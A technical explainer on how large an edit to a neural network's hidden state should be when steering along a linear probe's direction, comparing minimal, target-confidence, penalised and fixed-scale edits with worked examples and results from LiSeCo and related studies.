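# How Far to Move a Hidden State Across a Linear Concept Boundary

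## The edit, the probe and what a good edit size must achieve

A neural network computes its answer in layers. Each layer turns the list of numbers from the previous layer into a new list, and the list at an intermediate layer is the network's *hidden state* for that input. An image classifier may have one hidden state per picture at a given layer, while a language model has one for every token (a word or part of a word). A hidden state contains hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a single number rarely corresponds to anything a person would name. Concepts such as "negative sentiment" or "fracture present" tend to correspond to weighted sums of many numbers, or equivalently to directions in the space of hidden states.

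Once researchers have such a direction, they can edit the hidden state h by adding a vector along it. The remaining layers then compute an answer from the edited state h' instead of h, while the network's weights stay the same. Researchers still have to choose the vector's length. A short vector may leave the answer unchanged, and a long one may result in a hidden state unlike any that real inputs produce.

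### Why anyone edits a hidden state

The clearest case is a hypothetical one from medicine, in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, 2024). A doctor using a chest X-ray classifier sees an edema that the network has missed, enters the correct finding, and wants the classifier's output to reflect it. The doctor could overrule the output by hand, but the findings and the final prediction may be related in ways the doctor does not know, and the network's later layers already encode some version of that relation. The paper's method for black-box classifiers therefore edits the hidden state to fit the doctor's finding and reruns the rest of the network.

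Other people edit hidden states as an experiment. In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) tested whether a language model uses its representation of relative clauses to choose between a singular and a plural verb. They altered that representation in the hidden state and measured how the model's word predictions changed. Others edit hidden states to change what a model writes. In *LiSeCo*, Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024) built a controller that does this during generation to keep text from turning toxic or negative.

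These people would not all call the same edit a success. The doctor cares whether the prediction improves. A linguist needs the edit to leave every other feature unchanged, or the experiment proves little. Someone running a chatbot can accept some change to other features as long as the text still reads well.

### The probe and its boundary

A *linear probe* is the usual tool for finding the direction. It is a small classifier that researchers train separately from the network, on hidden states with a label for whether the concept is present. For a hidden state h it computes one number, the *probe logit*:

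g = w·h + b

Here w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h, w·h is the sum of the products of matching entries, and b is a constant. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−g)) turns the logit g into a probability that the concept is present. This probability is one half when g = 0, higher when g is positive and lower when g is negative. The hidden states with g = 0 form a flat surface called the *decision boundary*, and w is perpendicular to it, pointing towards the side where the concept is present.

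Moving one unit along w changes the logit by |w|, the length of w. The signed distance from h to the boundary is therefore g/|w|, which is negative on the side where the concept is absent. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) used this geometry on images instead of hidden states. For a linear classifier, it gives the smallest change that reaches the boundary as −g·w/|w|², a step perpendicular to the boundary. Any sideways component would add length without changing the logit. This step ends on the boundary, where the probability is exactly one half, so the *DeepFool* experiments lengthened it by 2% to cross the boundary.

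### One formula for every rule

If the push runs along w, every rule for choosing its size has the same form:

h' = h + t · w/|w|

Dividing w by its length gives a unit vector, so t is the edit size, and the logit after the edit is g + t|w|. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to fit probes for such edits, uses this form. The rules differ only in t.

The *minimal edit* sets t to −g/|w|, just enough to reach the boundary. A *target-confidence edit* uses a target probability p above one half and sets t to (ln(p/(1−p)) − g)/|w|, or to zero if the probe already gives p or more. A *penalised edit* uses the t that minimises a weighted sum of the probe's error and the distance moved. A *fixed-scale shift* uses the same t for every hidden state. In practice, the fixed shift is often along the difference-of-means vector (the average hidden state with the concept minus the average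 without it), which may not be parallel to w. Using the direction of w for all four edits lets us compare their lengths alone.

An example with a two-dimensional hidden state shows how much the rules can differ. Let w = (1.2, 1.6) and b = 0, so that |w| = 2, and start from h = (−1, −0.5). The logit is −1.2 − 0.8 = −2 and the probability is 0.119, so the probe classifies the concept as absent. The distance from h to the boundary is 1, and the minimal edit moves h to (−0.4, 0.3), where the logit is zero. The table adds two inputs, one far on the wrong side at g = −8 and one already on the right side at g = +1. Each cell gives the edit size and then the probe's probability after the edit.

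| Rule | Input at g = −2 | Input at g = −8 | Input at g = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal edit | 1, giving 0.5 | 4, giving 0.5 | 0, stays at 0.731 |
| Target of 0.95 | 2.47, giving 0.95 | 5.47, giving 0.95 | 0.97, giving 0.95 |
| Target of 0.9999 | 5.61, giving 0.9999 | 8.61, giving 0.9999 | 4.11, giving 0.9999 |
| Fixed shift of 3 | 3, giving 0.982 | 3, giving 0.119 | 3, giving 0.999 |

A fixed shift of 3 seems to suit the first input. However, it leaves the second on the wrong side of the boundary, at the logit where the first began, and it raises the third to a probability of 0.999, though that input needed no edit. For the first input, reaching the target of 0.9999 takes an edit more than five times the minimal size, and the only gain is a higher probe score.

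That scale depends partly on how the probe was fitted, so two probes with the same boundary can require different edits to reach a confidence of 0.95. Doubling both w and b leaves the boundary and the minimal edit unchanged, but the first input's logit becomes −4, and the push needed to reach 0.95 falls from 2.47 to 1.74. This can happen with real probes. A flat surface often separates the labelled hidden states of language models almost perfectly, and Gao and colleagues point out that when the separation is complete, training without a penalty on the weights lets |w| grow without limit. They add such a penalty and tune it on held-out data.

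The same t can be a relatively large edit in one layer and a small one in another, because hidden states are much longer vectors in some layers than in others. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) therefore reports |h' − h|/|h|, the edit size as a fraction of the hidden state's original length. The same multiplier gave very different fractions across layers and models. Many of the edits that worked were modest by this measure, and the larger ones more often came with unstable or degenerate text.

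### The probe flipped, but did the model?

Every probability in the table is the probe's output. Adding enough of w to the hidden state necessarily raises the probe's logit and flips its prediction. The network doesn't use the probe, so how its later layers respond to h' depends on their own weights, which were set before w was fitted.

In the two-number example, suppose the later layers answer "yes" whenever the first number is positive. That number starts at −1, and an edit of size t adds 0.6t, so the model's answer flips once t passes 1.67. The minimal edit brings the probe to its boundary but leaves the answer unchanged, while the edit that raises the probe to 0.95 flips both the probe and the answer. Suppose instead that the answer depends on the sign of four times the first number minus three times the second. The edit then raises both terms by 2.4t, so their difference stays the same.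 The model's answer never changes, however large t becomes, even though the probe climbs to 0.9999 as before.

Something close to the second case does occur. In some settings in *Lagged Coupling* (2026), pushing along a probe's own direction had no effect on behaviour at any strength tested. The likely reason, given in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026), is that probes pick up directions that predict the concept well but have little influence on later layers. When the researchers confined their probes to the more influential directions, steering improved substantially, and median accuracy at detecting the concept fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

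Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured both kinds of flip in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct as it judged factual statements true or false under an instruction to deceive. They split each hidden state into features and deleted chosen groups of them. Deleting features that weighed heavily in the probe, but to which the model's answer was not especially sensitive, shifted the probe's reading by 24% and flipped 6% of the answers. Deleting features that mattered to both shifted the probe's reading by 5% and flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many features they deleted. The shift in the probe's reading therefore can't substitute for measuring the change in the model's answers. These figures can't be used to choose t, however, because deleting features is a different operation from pushing along w.

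Gao and colleagues take the same approach. They aimed for a probe probability of 0.9999 when adding a concept and 0.0001 when removing one, and reached the target in every case they evaluated. They then had a separate language model judge the resulting text, because reaching the probe target does not guarantee anything about what the model writes.

### Measuring the flip rate

The *flip rate* is the share of inputs on which the edit changes the model's own prediction as intended. Flips are easy to count when the model chooses between two answers. Tiwari and colleagues subtracted the model's logit for "False" from its logit for "True" and recorded a flip whenever the sign of the difference changed. They counted flips in either direction, which can mislead if only one direction is wanted. In one run over 800 statements, 86 answers flipped from true to false and 4 from false to true.

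In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) used the drop in accuracy instead. BERT had to fill the blank in sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door" with "locks" or "lock", and they edited the hidden state to switch the subject between singular and plural. BERT got 98.62% of the sentences right before the edit, so nearly every flip showed up as an error, and the accuracy drop is close to a flip rate.

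Laguna and colleagues measured success by how much the classifier's prediction error fell after a user supplied concept values, rather than by counting flips. They plotted two standard measures of classification quality that do not depend on a single cut-off, because the right cut-off is hard to settle in high-stakes decisions. This approach detects an edit that raises the probability of the correct class from 0.6 to 0.8, which a flip count misses. Edits improved an ordinary classifier of animal photographs, but on chest X-rays, which had motivated the work, they did not help until the researchers fine-tuned the network to respond to them.

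Free text has no single answer for an edit to flip, so an outside judge has to label or grade it. Cheng and Amo Alonso ran each continuation through a separate toxicity or sentiment classifier and labelled it toxic or negative if the classifier's probability exceeded one half. The unedited model had continued half of their test prompts badly, so the edit had something to fix. They used the other half to check that the edit did no harm where it wasn't needed. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini to grade how clearly a response expressed the target concept, on a scale of 0, 1 or 2. An average grade of 1 could mean that every response shifted a little or that half of them shifted completely.

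### Measuring side effects

*Side effects* are unintended changes in anything else the model does. One can look for them in the hidden state. Canby and colleagues trained a second set of probes on separate data, only to check the edits. One probe tested whether the subject's number had really changed. Another tested whether the number of the nearby noun ("keys" in the example) had stayed the same, and the less this probe's output moved, the more *selective* they called the edit. This method catches damage before it reaches the model's output, but only damage to properties that someone thought to probe.

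The simplest check on the output is whether the model still answers in the required form. Tiwari and colleagues interpreted flips only where the model kept producing a valid "True" or "False", which it did throughout. They also found that the next-token probabilities drifted only slightly from the unedited model's.

For longer text, the first thing to check is fluency, usually measured by *perplexity*, which is how improbable a text is to a language model. Cheng and Amo Alonso computed it with a model from a different family, because language models tend to give their own writing better scores. An edited model can stay fluent but become worse at arithmetic or easier to manipulate into producing something harmful. Yang and colleagues therefore tested edited models on general knowledge, mathematics, language understanding and instruction following, and also on social bias, truthfulness and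 resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. They arranged all scores so that higher is better, then subtracted the edited model's score on each test from the unedited model's score on the same prompts, so a positive difference means the edited model did worse.

It is hard to edit one behaviour without affecting others. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured these side effects across 67 behaviours and three language models, and found that similarity between the steering directions explained at most 23% of the spillover, so a concept whose direction looks unrelated to the edited one may still be affected. The damage also varies with the concept. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, by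 about 16 points when it steered for honesty and by 4 points when it steered for compassion.

An edit of size zero has no side effects, so a low damage score means little without the flip rate. Canby and colleagues therefore took the harmonic mean of selectivity and *completeness*, their measure of how fully the target property had changed, because this mean is low if either part is low. Their best linear method in BERT's final layer scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for selectivity, which combine to 0.83. Yang and colleagues instead varied the strength of each method and plotted the intended effect against the damage. With this curve, whoever chooses t can decide how much damage to accept for a flip, whereas a single score fixes that tradeoff in advance. The curve also allows two rules to be compared at the same level of intended effect.

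## Moving only as far as the boundary

The layers after the edit were trained on hidden states that the network itself produced. Once an edit moves h away from such a state, nobody can be sure how those layers will respond, and the uncertainty presumably grows with the distance. This is the main argument for the minimal edit. If the aim is to change the probe's classification, moving past the boundary adds risk without furthering that aim. The rule also leaves inputs already on the right side unedited, so the model's output for them doesn't change.

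Michaelov, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) make a more specific argument in *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models*, where they want to change the language a model writes in but keep the meaning. They hypothesize that a sentence's hidden state lies closer to that of its translation than to that of an unrelated sentence in the other language. From this they infer that the nearest point in the target language's region preserves the meaning. The hypothesis does not fully support this inference, because it compares the hidden states of real sentences, whereas the nearest point lies on the edge of the region and may not correspond to any sentence.

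### Deriving the shortest edit

Call the edit d. The task is to make its squared length |d|² as small as possible, subject to

w·(h + d) + b = 0

Squaring the length makes the algebra easier and doesn't change which edit is shortest. Since w·h + b is the probe logit g, the constraint reduces to w·d = −g. The standard method for such problems adds the constraint to the quantity being minimised, multiplied by an unknown number λ:

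|d|² + λ(w·d + g)

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to d is zero. That gives 2d + λw = 0, or d = −(λ/2)w, so the shortest edit must run along w. Putting this back into the constraint gives (λ/2)|w|² = g, hence λ/2 = g/|w|² and

d = −g·w/|w|²

Its length is |g|/|w|, which is 1 in the two-number example. An edit that reaches the same boundary by changing only the second number has length 1.25, and one that changes only the first has length 1.67.

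As written, the constraint would also move inputs that are already on the correct side back to the boundary. Requiring the new logit to be *at least* zero prevents this, because if g is already positive, d = 0 meets the requirement and is the shortest possible edit.

The same reasoning covers an allowed band of probe scores, with a lower limit L and an upper limit U on the logit:

- if g is below L, then d = (L − g)·w/|w|²
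- if g is above U, then d = (U − g)·w/|w|²
- if g is between them, then d = 0

A user who prefers probabilities can convert each limit to a logit, as with a target confidence. For example, a cap of 0.01 on the probability of toxic text corresponds to a logit of −4.60.

### LiSeCo and the step from all layers to one

*Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees* (Cheng, Baroni and Amo Alonso, 2024) builds the controller LiSeCo (Linear Semantic Control) on this projection. The first version capped the probability of toxic text. A later version, by Cheng and Amo Alonso, can also keep a probability within a range and covers more tasks.

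They began with a harder problem than the one above, which was to find a set of edits, one for each layer, with the smallest total squared length. After each edit, that layer's own probe must give a score within the limits, and the next layer must compute its hidden state from the edited one. An edit at layer 10 therefore changes what layer 11 receives, so a larger edit early on might make several later edits unnecessary. Finding the best combination would require working backwards through every layer and computing gradients as the model generates text. Even that would not guarantee the best answer, because the layers are highly nonlinear.

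Cheng and colleagues therefore dropped the link between layers. At each layer, they treat the incoming hidden state as given and find the shortest edit that satisfies the limits. They prove that the three-case formula above solves this smaller problem by checking each case in turn. If the score breaks a limit, the shortest edit brings it exactly to that limit, and if it breaks neither, the edit is zero.

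With this simplification, each edit is the shortest one for the state that reaches its layer, but the edits together may not disturb the model as little as possible. The limits still hold at every edited layer. The formula also takes little compute. In the first version, the time per token for Llama-3-8B rose from 0.113 to 0.132 seconds.

Cheng and colleagues also solved the reverse problem, minimising the unwanted probability under a cap on the length of the edit. The solution is a fixed-scale shift, which always moves the hidden state along the probe's direction by the full permitted length. The choice between the two rules therefore depends on whether the user has a firm limit on the probe's score or on the size of the edit.

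### The guarantee and the text

The later experiments aimed to reduce toxicity, reduce negative sentiment, and switch from English to Spanish in Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. Each layer had its own probe, trained on about 24,000 texts each for toxicity and sentiment, and 1,600 for language. In the middle layers, the probes correctly classified about 90% of held-out texts for toxicity, over 80% for sentiment and nearly all for language. LiSeCo then edited every layer from about the eighth onward.

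Cheng and colleagues swept a band 0.02 wide from 0.01 to 0.99. The probes' scores after the edit fell inside the band for every model and task. The theorem guarantees this, so the result confirms that the code implements the formula correctly.

The researchers used outside classifiers to check whether the generated text changed along with the hidden state. Lowering the band reduced the share of unwanted text in every model and on every task, so the setting can be used to control how much appears. The effect was largest for language, where the output ranged from almost no Spanish to almost all Spanish. Sentiment changed less, and toxicity changed least. Even the lowest setting did not eliminate toxic or negative text.

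Under a mathematical condition in the paper, the guarantee would apply to the text only if, at every possible hidden state, the probe gave the same score as running the remaining layers and rating the finished output. But a probe is trained on hidden states that real texts produce, and an edit can move h to places where the probe has seen no examples.

The first version of the work, which used Pythia-6.9B in place of Gemma and looked only at toxicity, measured the gap. If the probes had captured toxicity perfectly, the share of toxic continuations would have stayed at or below the cap, but it did so only for Mistral. The rank correlation between the probes' scores and the outside classifier's was 0.38 for Mistral, 0.20 for Llama and 0.06 for Pythia, the last too small to distinguish from zero. These results come from only 25 to 37 prompts per model that would have led to toxic text without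 intervention.

When Gemma switched from English to Spanish, it often wrote several more tokens of English first, even though the edit had already placed the hidden state within the band. Cheng and colleagues also tried prompts unlike the probes' training data. The average probability that Gemma's text was Spanish fell from 0.913 to 0.607 on speeches from the European Parliament and to 0.287 on computer code. Llama and Mistral stayed near 0.99 on the speeches and at about 0.9 on code. When Gemma failed, it often wrote in French or Portuguese. A probe trained only to separate English from Spanish could classify text in either language as Spanish.

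### One layer or many

The researchers also varied which layers LiSeCo edited to switch the text to Spanish. Each cell below gives the average probability that the text is Spanish, followed by the text's perplexity (lower means more fluent).

| Layers edited | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.437, 10.6 | 0.456, 10.2 | 0.467, 16.2 |
| Middle only | 0.783, 9.0 | 0.456, 11.1 | 0.574, 8.6 |
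| Last only | 0.400, 8.6 | 0.446, 10.6 | 0.416, 7.8 |
| Eighth onward | 0.987, 11.0 | 0.919, 10.6 | 0.988, 11.8 |
| All | 0.987, 21.5 | 0.964, 10.4 | 0.975, 41.8 |

Editing a single layer had much less effect than editing many. Llama's middle layer was the best single layer to edit, but editing it still achieved much less than editing the later layers together. In Gemma, editing the first layer and editing the middle layer both gave 0.456, which suggests that neither had much effect on the language. The low perplexities in the single-layer rows are weak evidence in favor of single-layer editing, because much of that text was not in Spanish.

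The bottom row is a problem for the argument from least disturbance, because a series of edits can do a lot of damage even when each is the shortest possible for its layer. Including the first layers nearly doubled the perplexity of Llama's text and more than tripled that of Mistral's, with no gain in Spanish. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this happens because the first layers are still building up the meaning of the input.

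### How it compares with other methods

Cheng and colleagues compared LiSeCo with two other methods, both of which edit the hidden states for every input. ActAdd runs two contrasting prompts, such as "hello" and "hola", through the model and adds the difference between their hidden states, scaled by a fixed strength. AcT rescales and shifts each number in the hidden state by amounts learned from examples, so that hidden states with the unwanted trait resemble those without it.

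LiSeCo was nearly perfect at the switch to Spanish, where it also had the lowest perplexity of the methods. It roughly matched AcT and beat the other methods at both reducing negative sentiment and keeping the text fluent. These comparisons used a band from 0 to 0.005, the setting that worked best.

The most direct support for leaving good inputs alone comes from prompts that the unedited model already continued acceptably. On these prompts, LiSeCo kept the tone and perplexity of the text close to the original. ActAdd made the text less fluent, and AcT did too, but to a lesser extent.

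It's hard to attribute any of this to edit size alone. ActAdd took its direction from a single pair of prompts and edited one layer at the first token, while LiSeCo took its directions from thousands of labelled texts and edited about two thirds of the layers. A fair test of edit size would keep the directions, layers and token positions the same and change only t.

Perplexity is also unreliable here. At strengths of 1 and above, ActAdd tended to produce strings of repeated tokens, which can have low perplexity because they are very predictable. In the first version of the work, the authors rated texts for naturalness without knowing which method had produced them. Their ratings did not correlate with perplexity, because some of the broken texts had low perplexity.

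Michaelov and colleagues avoided that problem by measuring fluency with simple statistics on short word sequences. They tested eight models on stories in English, Spanish, Hindi and Chinese. A text counted as a success only if it was in the right language, was closer in meaning to the story's correct ending than to a wrong one, and was not unusually improbable. For most of the models, LiSeCo did at least as well as adding a difference-of-means vector, and it needed much less tuning. But this comparison has the same weakness as the earlier one, because LiSeCo edited several layers and the difference-of-means method edited only one.

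### The edit as feedback control

The band rule can be read as a feedback controller, and *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) develops this interpretation. The hidden state changes from layer to layer much as a physical system changes over time. The probe acts as a sensor that measures one feature of the state, and the edit is the correction. The edit counts as feedback because its size depends on the current measurement, whereas a fixed-scale shift is the same whatever the probe measures. Control engineers call the range in which the edit is zero a *dead zone*, as when a thermostat leaves the heating off while the room is warm enough.

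This reading suggests why editing at many layers worked better than editing at one. If the layers after an edit carry the hidden state back out of the band, a controller at the next layer can measure this and correct it again, which a single edit can't do. Amo Alonso and Pavone also regard the layer-by-layer shortcut as provisional, and name coordinating the edits across all layers as the natural next step.

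In Llama-3-8B, the edit reduced negativity while the text stayed as natural as the unedited model's, but this is the same result reported for LiSeCo, so it adds no independent support. The edit was also applied to π0.5, a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. In the Libero simulator, it made the robot move more slowly, and the robot still completed its tasks as often as before. Speed is a quantity with no natural dividing line at a probability of one half, so the user has to choose the limits. That choice is easy to overlook with toxicity, where the probe's boundary can seem like the obvious place to stop.

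### Stopping where the probe is undecided

A serious objection to stopping at the boundary is that the probe cannot classify a hidden state there, because it assigns each class a probability of exactly one half. The edit removes the evidence for the wrong answer without adding any for the right one. The edited state may also be unusual. If the probe separates the two classes by a wide margin, few real inputs have hidden states near the boundary, and the shortest edit leaves h there. This makes the claim that a short edit keeps the hidden state close to familiar ones look weaker.

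*DeepFool* encountered a practical form of this problem. For nonlinear classifiers, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues replaced the classifier with a linear approximation at the current image, projected the image onto the approximation's boundary, and repeated these steps until the label changed. They added the extra 2% because this process could end on the boundary itself. In the two-number example, the addition raises the probability only from 0.5 to 0.51, and for the input at g = −8 it raises it to 0.54. This is enough to change a label but does little to answer the objection.

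The objection is stronger because *DeepFool* was meant to fool image classifiers. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for the smallest change to an image that alters the classifier's answer, and a change that also altered the subject of the picture would have defeated that purpose. For the network GoogLeNet, the average change was about 0.2% of the length of the image vector. In one of their examples, a classifier relabels a whale as a turtle although the picture still plainly shows a whale. Someone who edits a hidden state wants the concept itself to change, and the same formula does not ensure that.

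Defenders of the projection can reply that the limit can lie anywhere inside the allowed region, not only at the boundary. The formula still gives the shortest edit that reaches it. LiSeCo works this way, and its best setting capped the probability of the unwanted concept at 0.005, a logit of −5.29.

The stricter limit answers the objection about undecided states but requires larger edits. For a probe with |w| = 2 and a hidden state on the toxic side at g = +2, reaching the boundary takes an edit of length 1, while reaching the stricter limit takes one of length 3.65. The dead zone also shrinks. A hidden state to which the probe gives a 10% chance of toxicity is already on the non-toxic side of the boundary, so the minimal edit would leave it unchanged. Under the stricter limit it moves by 1.55, which is further than the toxic state moves to reach the boundary.

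## Pushing past the boundary to a chosen probe confidence

An edit that stops at the boundary works only if the boundary is in the right place. Researchers estimate w and b from a limited number of labelled hidden states, and a different sample would have given a slightly different boundary, which the edited state might not reach. Pushing further gives a margin against such errors and against later layers weakening the change.

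Suppose a second team trains a probe in the two-number example and gets the direction (0.8, 0.6) instead of (0.6, 0.8), with a boundary that also passes through zero. The cosine of the angle between the two directions is 0.96, so they are nearly parallel. The minimal edit moves h to (−0.4, 0.3), which is on the first team's boundary but 0.14 short of the second team's. The edit to a confidence of 0.95 moves h to (0.48, 1.48), which is 1.27 past the second team's boundary.

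Real probes for one concept can disagree by more than this. Gao and colleagues refitted the probe 20 times at every layer, each time leaving out a random 20% of the labelled examples. They averaged the cosine between the refitted directions for each of 18 model-dataset pairs, and the median of these averages was 0.90.

The argument from later layers is harder to turn into a specific amount of overshoot. In the earlier example, the 0.95 edit flipped the model's answer and the minimal edit didn't. With different weights in the later layers, the threshold could have been anywhere, so the only way to find out how much overshoot is enough is to test the model itself.

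### The formula

As before, a hidden state that already meets the target p* needs no edit. For the others, the size is

t = (logit(p*) − g)/|w|

where logit(p*) stands for ln(p*/(1 − p*)). To remove a concept, the user picks a p* below one half. The same formula then gives a negative t, and the edit applies only when the probe's probability is above p*. Gao and colleagues take this rule from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors*. It is also the formula that LiSeCo uses when its limit lies beyond the boundary, so the two methods agree once the user has chosen the same limit.

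The first term of the formula, −g/|w|, is the distance to the boundary and differs between inputs. The second, logit(p*)/|w|, is the overshoot and is the same for every input. Every edited hidden state therefore ends on the same flat surface, parallel to the boundary and a fixed distance beyond it.

The overshoot grows slowly as the target approaches a confidence of 1. The logit is 2.94 for a target of 0.95, 4.60 for 0.99 and 9.21 for 0.9999, so going from 0.99 to 0.9999 doubles the overshoot. A target of exactly 1 would require an infinitely long edit.

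The formula would pull hidden states back to p* if the probe's confidence were already higher, so the rule is to leave those states unchanged. This rule matters more when more inputs start above the target. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, makes a related comparison using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a hidden state as a sum of many learned features. One version always set the chosen feature to a multiple of its highest recorded value, and the other did so only if the feature was below that target. Their average scores were close, perhaps because few hidden states already exceeded such a high target.

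### What a confidence of 0.95 is worth in distance

A margin against a misplaced boundary must be a distance in hidden-state space. The target p* sets a logit instead, and the distance that logit corresponds to depends on |w|. The table extends the earlier example by doubling w and b three times, which leaves the boundary in place. The first three columns of edit sizes are for the example's first input, which starts one unit short of the boundary. The last one is for the input that starts half a unit past it.

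| Length of w | To the boundary | To 0.95 | To 0.9999 | To 0.95, starting past the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2.47 | 5.61 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.74 | 3.30 | 0.24 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.37 | 2.15 | 0 |
| 16 | 1 | 1.18 | 1.58 | 0 |

All four probes classify every hidden state identically, but the edit to 0.9999 is more than three times as long with the first probe as with the last. The last column shows that |w| also determines which inputs are edited at all. If |w| were 200, the edit to 0.9999 would have length 1.05, which is less than the 1.15 needed to reach the second team's boundary. Despite its nominal confidence, that edit would not protect against a small error in the probe's direction.

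Training can produce a |w| that large. Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear probe, minimises the average of ln(1 + e^(−m)) over the training examples, where m is the logit if the example has the concept and minus the logit if it doesn't. This makes m positive whenever the probe is right. If some boundary classifies every training example correctly, each doubling of its w and b doubles every m and lowers the average, so no finite w is best.

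Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that under gradient descent without a penalty, the direction of w nevertheless converges to that of the maximum-margin boundary, the one whose nearest training examples are as far away as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, describes late training as mostly lengthening w while its direction slowly turns. As |w| grows, the overshoot shrinks towards zero for any p* below 1, and the target-confidence edit approaches the minimal edit. In practice, |w| depends on when the optimiser stopped, and that stopping point wasn't chosen with edit sizes in mind.

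This case is normal for language models because a hidden state often contains about as many numbers as there are labelled examples, or more. Gao and colleagues checked 28 layers on each of six datasets and found a flat surface that perfectly separated the training examples in 152 of the 168 combinations.

To keep w finite, Gao and colleagues add a *ridge penalty*, (λ/2)|w|², to the quantity that training minimises. A larger λ makes the best w shorter. They try 100 values of λ, the largest a million times the smallest, and keep the one with the highest accuracy on held-out examples. This is a sensible way to find a good boundary but a poor way to set |w|, because accuracy depends only on which side of the boundary each example falls. Several values of λ can tie, and the search then keeps the largest of them, because it starts with the largest and switches only when accuracy improves. That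 gives the shortest w of the tied values, and so the longest edit. If the search had started with the smallest λ, the same target of 0.9999 could have required a much shorter edit.

### Calibrating the probe

The target p* would at least have a definite meaning if the probe were *calibrated*, so that its probabilities matched real frequencies. For example, 95% of the hidden states to which a calibrated probe gives a probability of 0.95 have the concept. The standard correction for a badly calibrated classifier is *temperature scaling*, which divides every logit by a positive number T fitted on held-out examples. For a linear probe, this means dividing w and b by T, which changes |w| without moving the boundary. According to *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026), temperature scaling is the only linear calibration method that preserves a classifier's decisions.

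The probes in the table differ only in scale, so temperature scaling would make them identical if T were fitted to the same examples for each. For an overconfident probe, the fitted T is above 1, which multiplies the overshoot by T. With T = 2, for instance, the first probe's edit to 0.95 grows from 2.47 to 3.94.

A fitted temperature generalises poorly to other datasets (*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, 2026), so a probe calibrated on film reviews may be miscalibrated on news. Extreme targets are also hard to check, because a calibrated probe makes only about one error in 10,000 among hidden states at 0.9999, and few labelled datasets are large enough to measure that rate. And if a probe gets every held-out example right, the best-fitting T shrinks towards zero and the overshoot disappears again. Some of Gao and colleagues' probes come close to perfect accuracy, telling true statements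 about cities from false ones over 99% of the time.

A deeper problem is that calibration describes hidden states that real inputs produce, while the edit creates a new one. Even perfect calibration therefore doesn't guarantee that 95% of hidden states pushed to the probe's 0.95 surface have the concept in any sense that affects the later layers.

### Steering to 0.9999

Gao and colleagues tested their targets of 0.9999 and 0.0001 on four datasets: factual statements (CounterFact), hate speech (HateXplain), sarcastic headlines (Sarcasm) and sentiment (STSA). They steered in both directions on each dataset, which made eight settings. For every prompt, they applied the rule layer by layer, at 18 to 26 layers. In three settings, they skipped layers whose probes were too inaccurate. The table gives the share of layer–prompt pairs that needed an edit, and the edit sizes.

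| Setting | Pairs edited | Median size | 90th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, true to false | 83% | 10.5 | 66.5 | 97.5 |
| CounterFact, false to true | 56% | 6.9 | 59.3 | 81.5 |
| HateXplain, towards hate | 65% | 6.8 | 49.0 | 67.5 |
| HateXplain, away from hate | 54% | 4.7 | 24.5 | 249 |
| Sarcasm, towards sarcasm | 72% | 8.8 | 28.0 | 143 |
| Sarcasm, towards sincerity | 63% | 6.2 | 30.8 | 211 |
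| STSA, towards negative | 62% | 3.6 | 21.3 | 184 |
| STSA, towards positive | 79% | 12.4 | 29.3 | 130 |

The probe's success rate was 1.000 in all eight settings, but the formula guarantees that, as it does with LiSeCo's band. The edit sizes are more informative. In most settings the largest edit was more than ten times the median, and most of the extreme values came from the late layers. The edit of 249 came from layer 26, where the median was also 249, so an unusual prompt can't explain it. More likely causes are a small |w| at that layer or hidden states that are much longer there. If every hidden state were ten times as long, an equivalent probe would have weights one tenth the size, and each edit would be ten times as long but the same size relative to the hidden state. Without the lengths of the hidden states, we can't tell whether 249 was a large edit or a moderate one for that layer.

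The share of pairs that needed no edit may also be a sign that the probes were overconfident. The HateXplain runs started from neutral prompts, yet 35% of the pairs already had a probability of at least 0.9999 when the aim was to add hate, and 46% had one of at most 0.0001 when the aim was to remove it. Edits at earlier layers may have moved some of these hidden states to the target. If they didn't, the probes gave extreme probabilities to many neutral prompts that should have scored near 0.5.

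### What the judge found in the text

Gao and colleagues tested the model's output separately, using 100 neutral prompts for film reviews with three random seeds each. They compared their probe's direction with one from another method, Gaussian Concept Subspace (GCS), and used the target-confidence rule to set the size of the edits for both. A language model that was not told which method had produced each text discarded invalid outputs and scored the rest from 1 to 10.

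| Average score | Unedited | GCS direction | Ridge probe's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the target sentiment | 1.74 | 2.14 | 2.88 |
| Overall steering success | 5.61 | 5.76 | 6.05 |
| Output quality | not scored | 7.88 | 7.91 |
| Naturalness | not scored | 7.89 | 7.93 |

The ridge probe's direction did better, but the gain in sentiment was only 1.14 points on a ten-point scale, which is modest for a rule meant to make the probe nearly certain. The shortfall is clearer in one of the paper's sample outputs, where the model wrote that "understanding diverse perspectives fosters a richer and more inclusive society" after a push towards hate speech.

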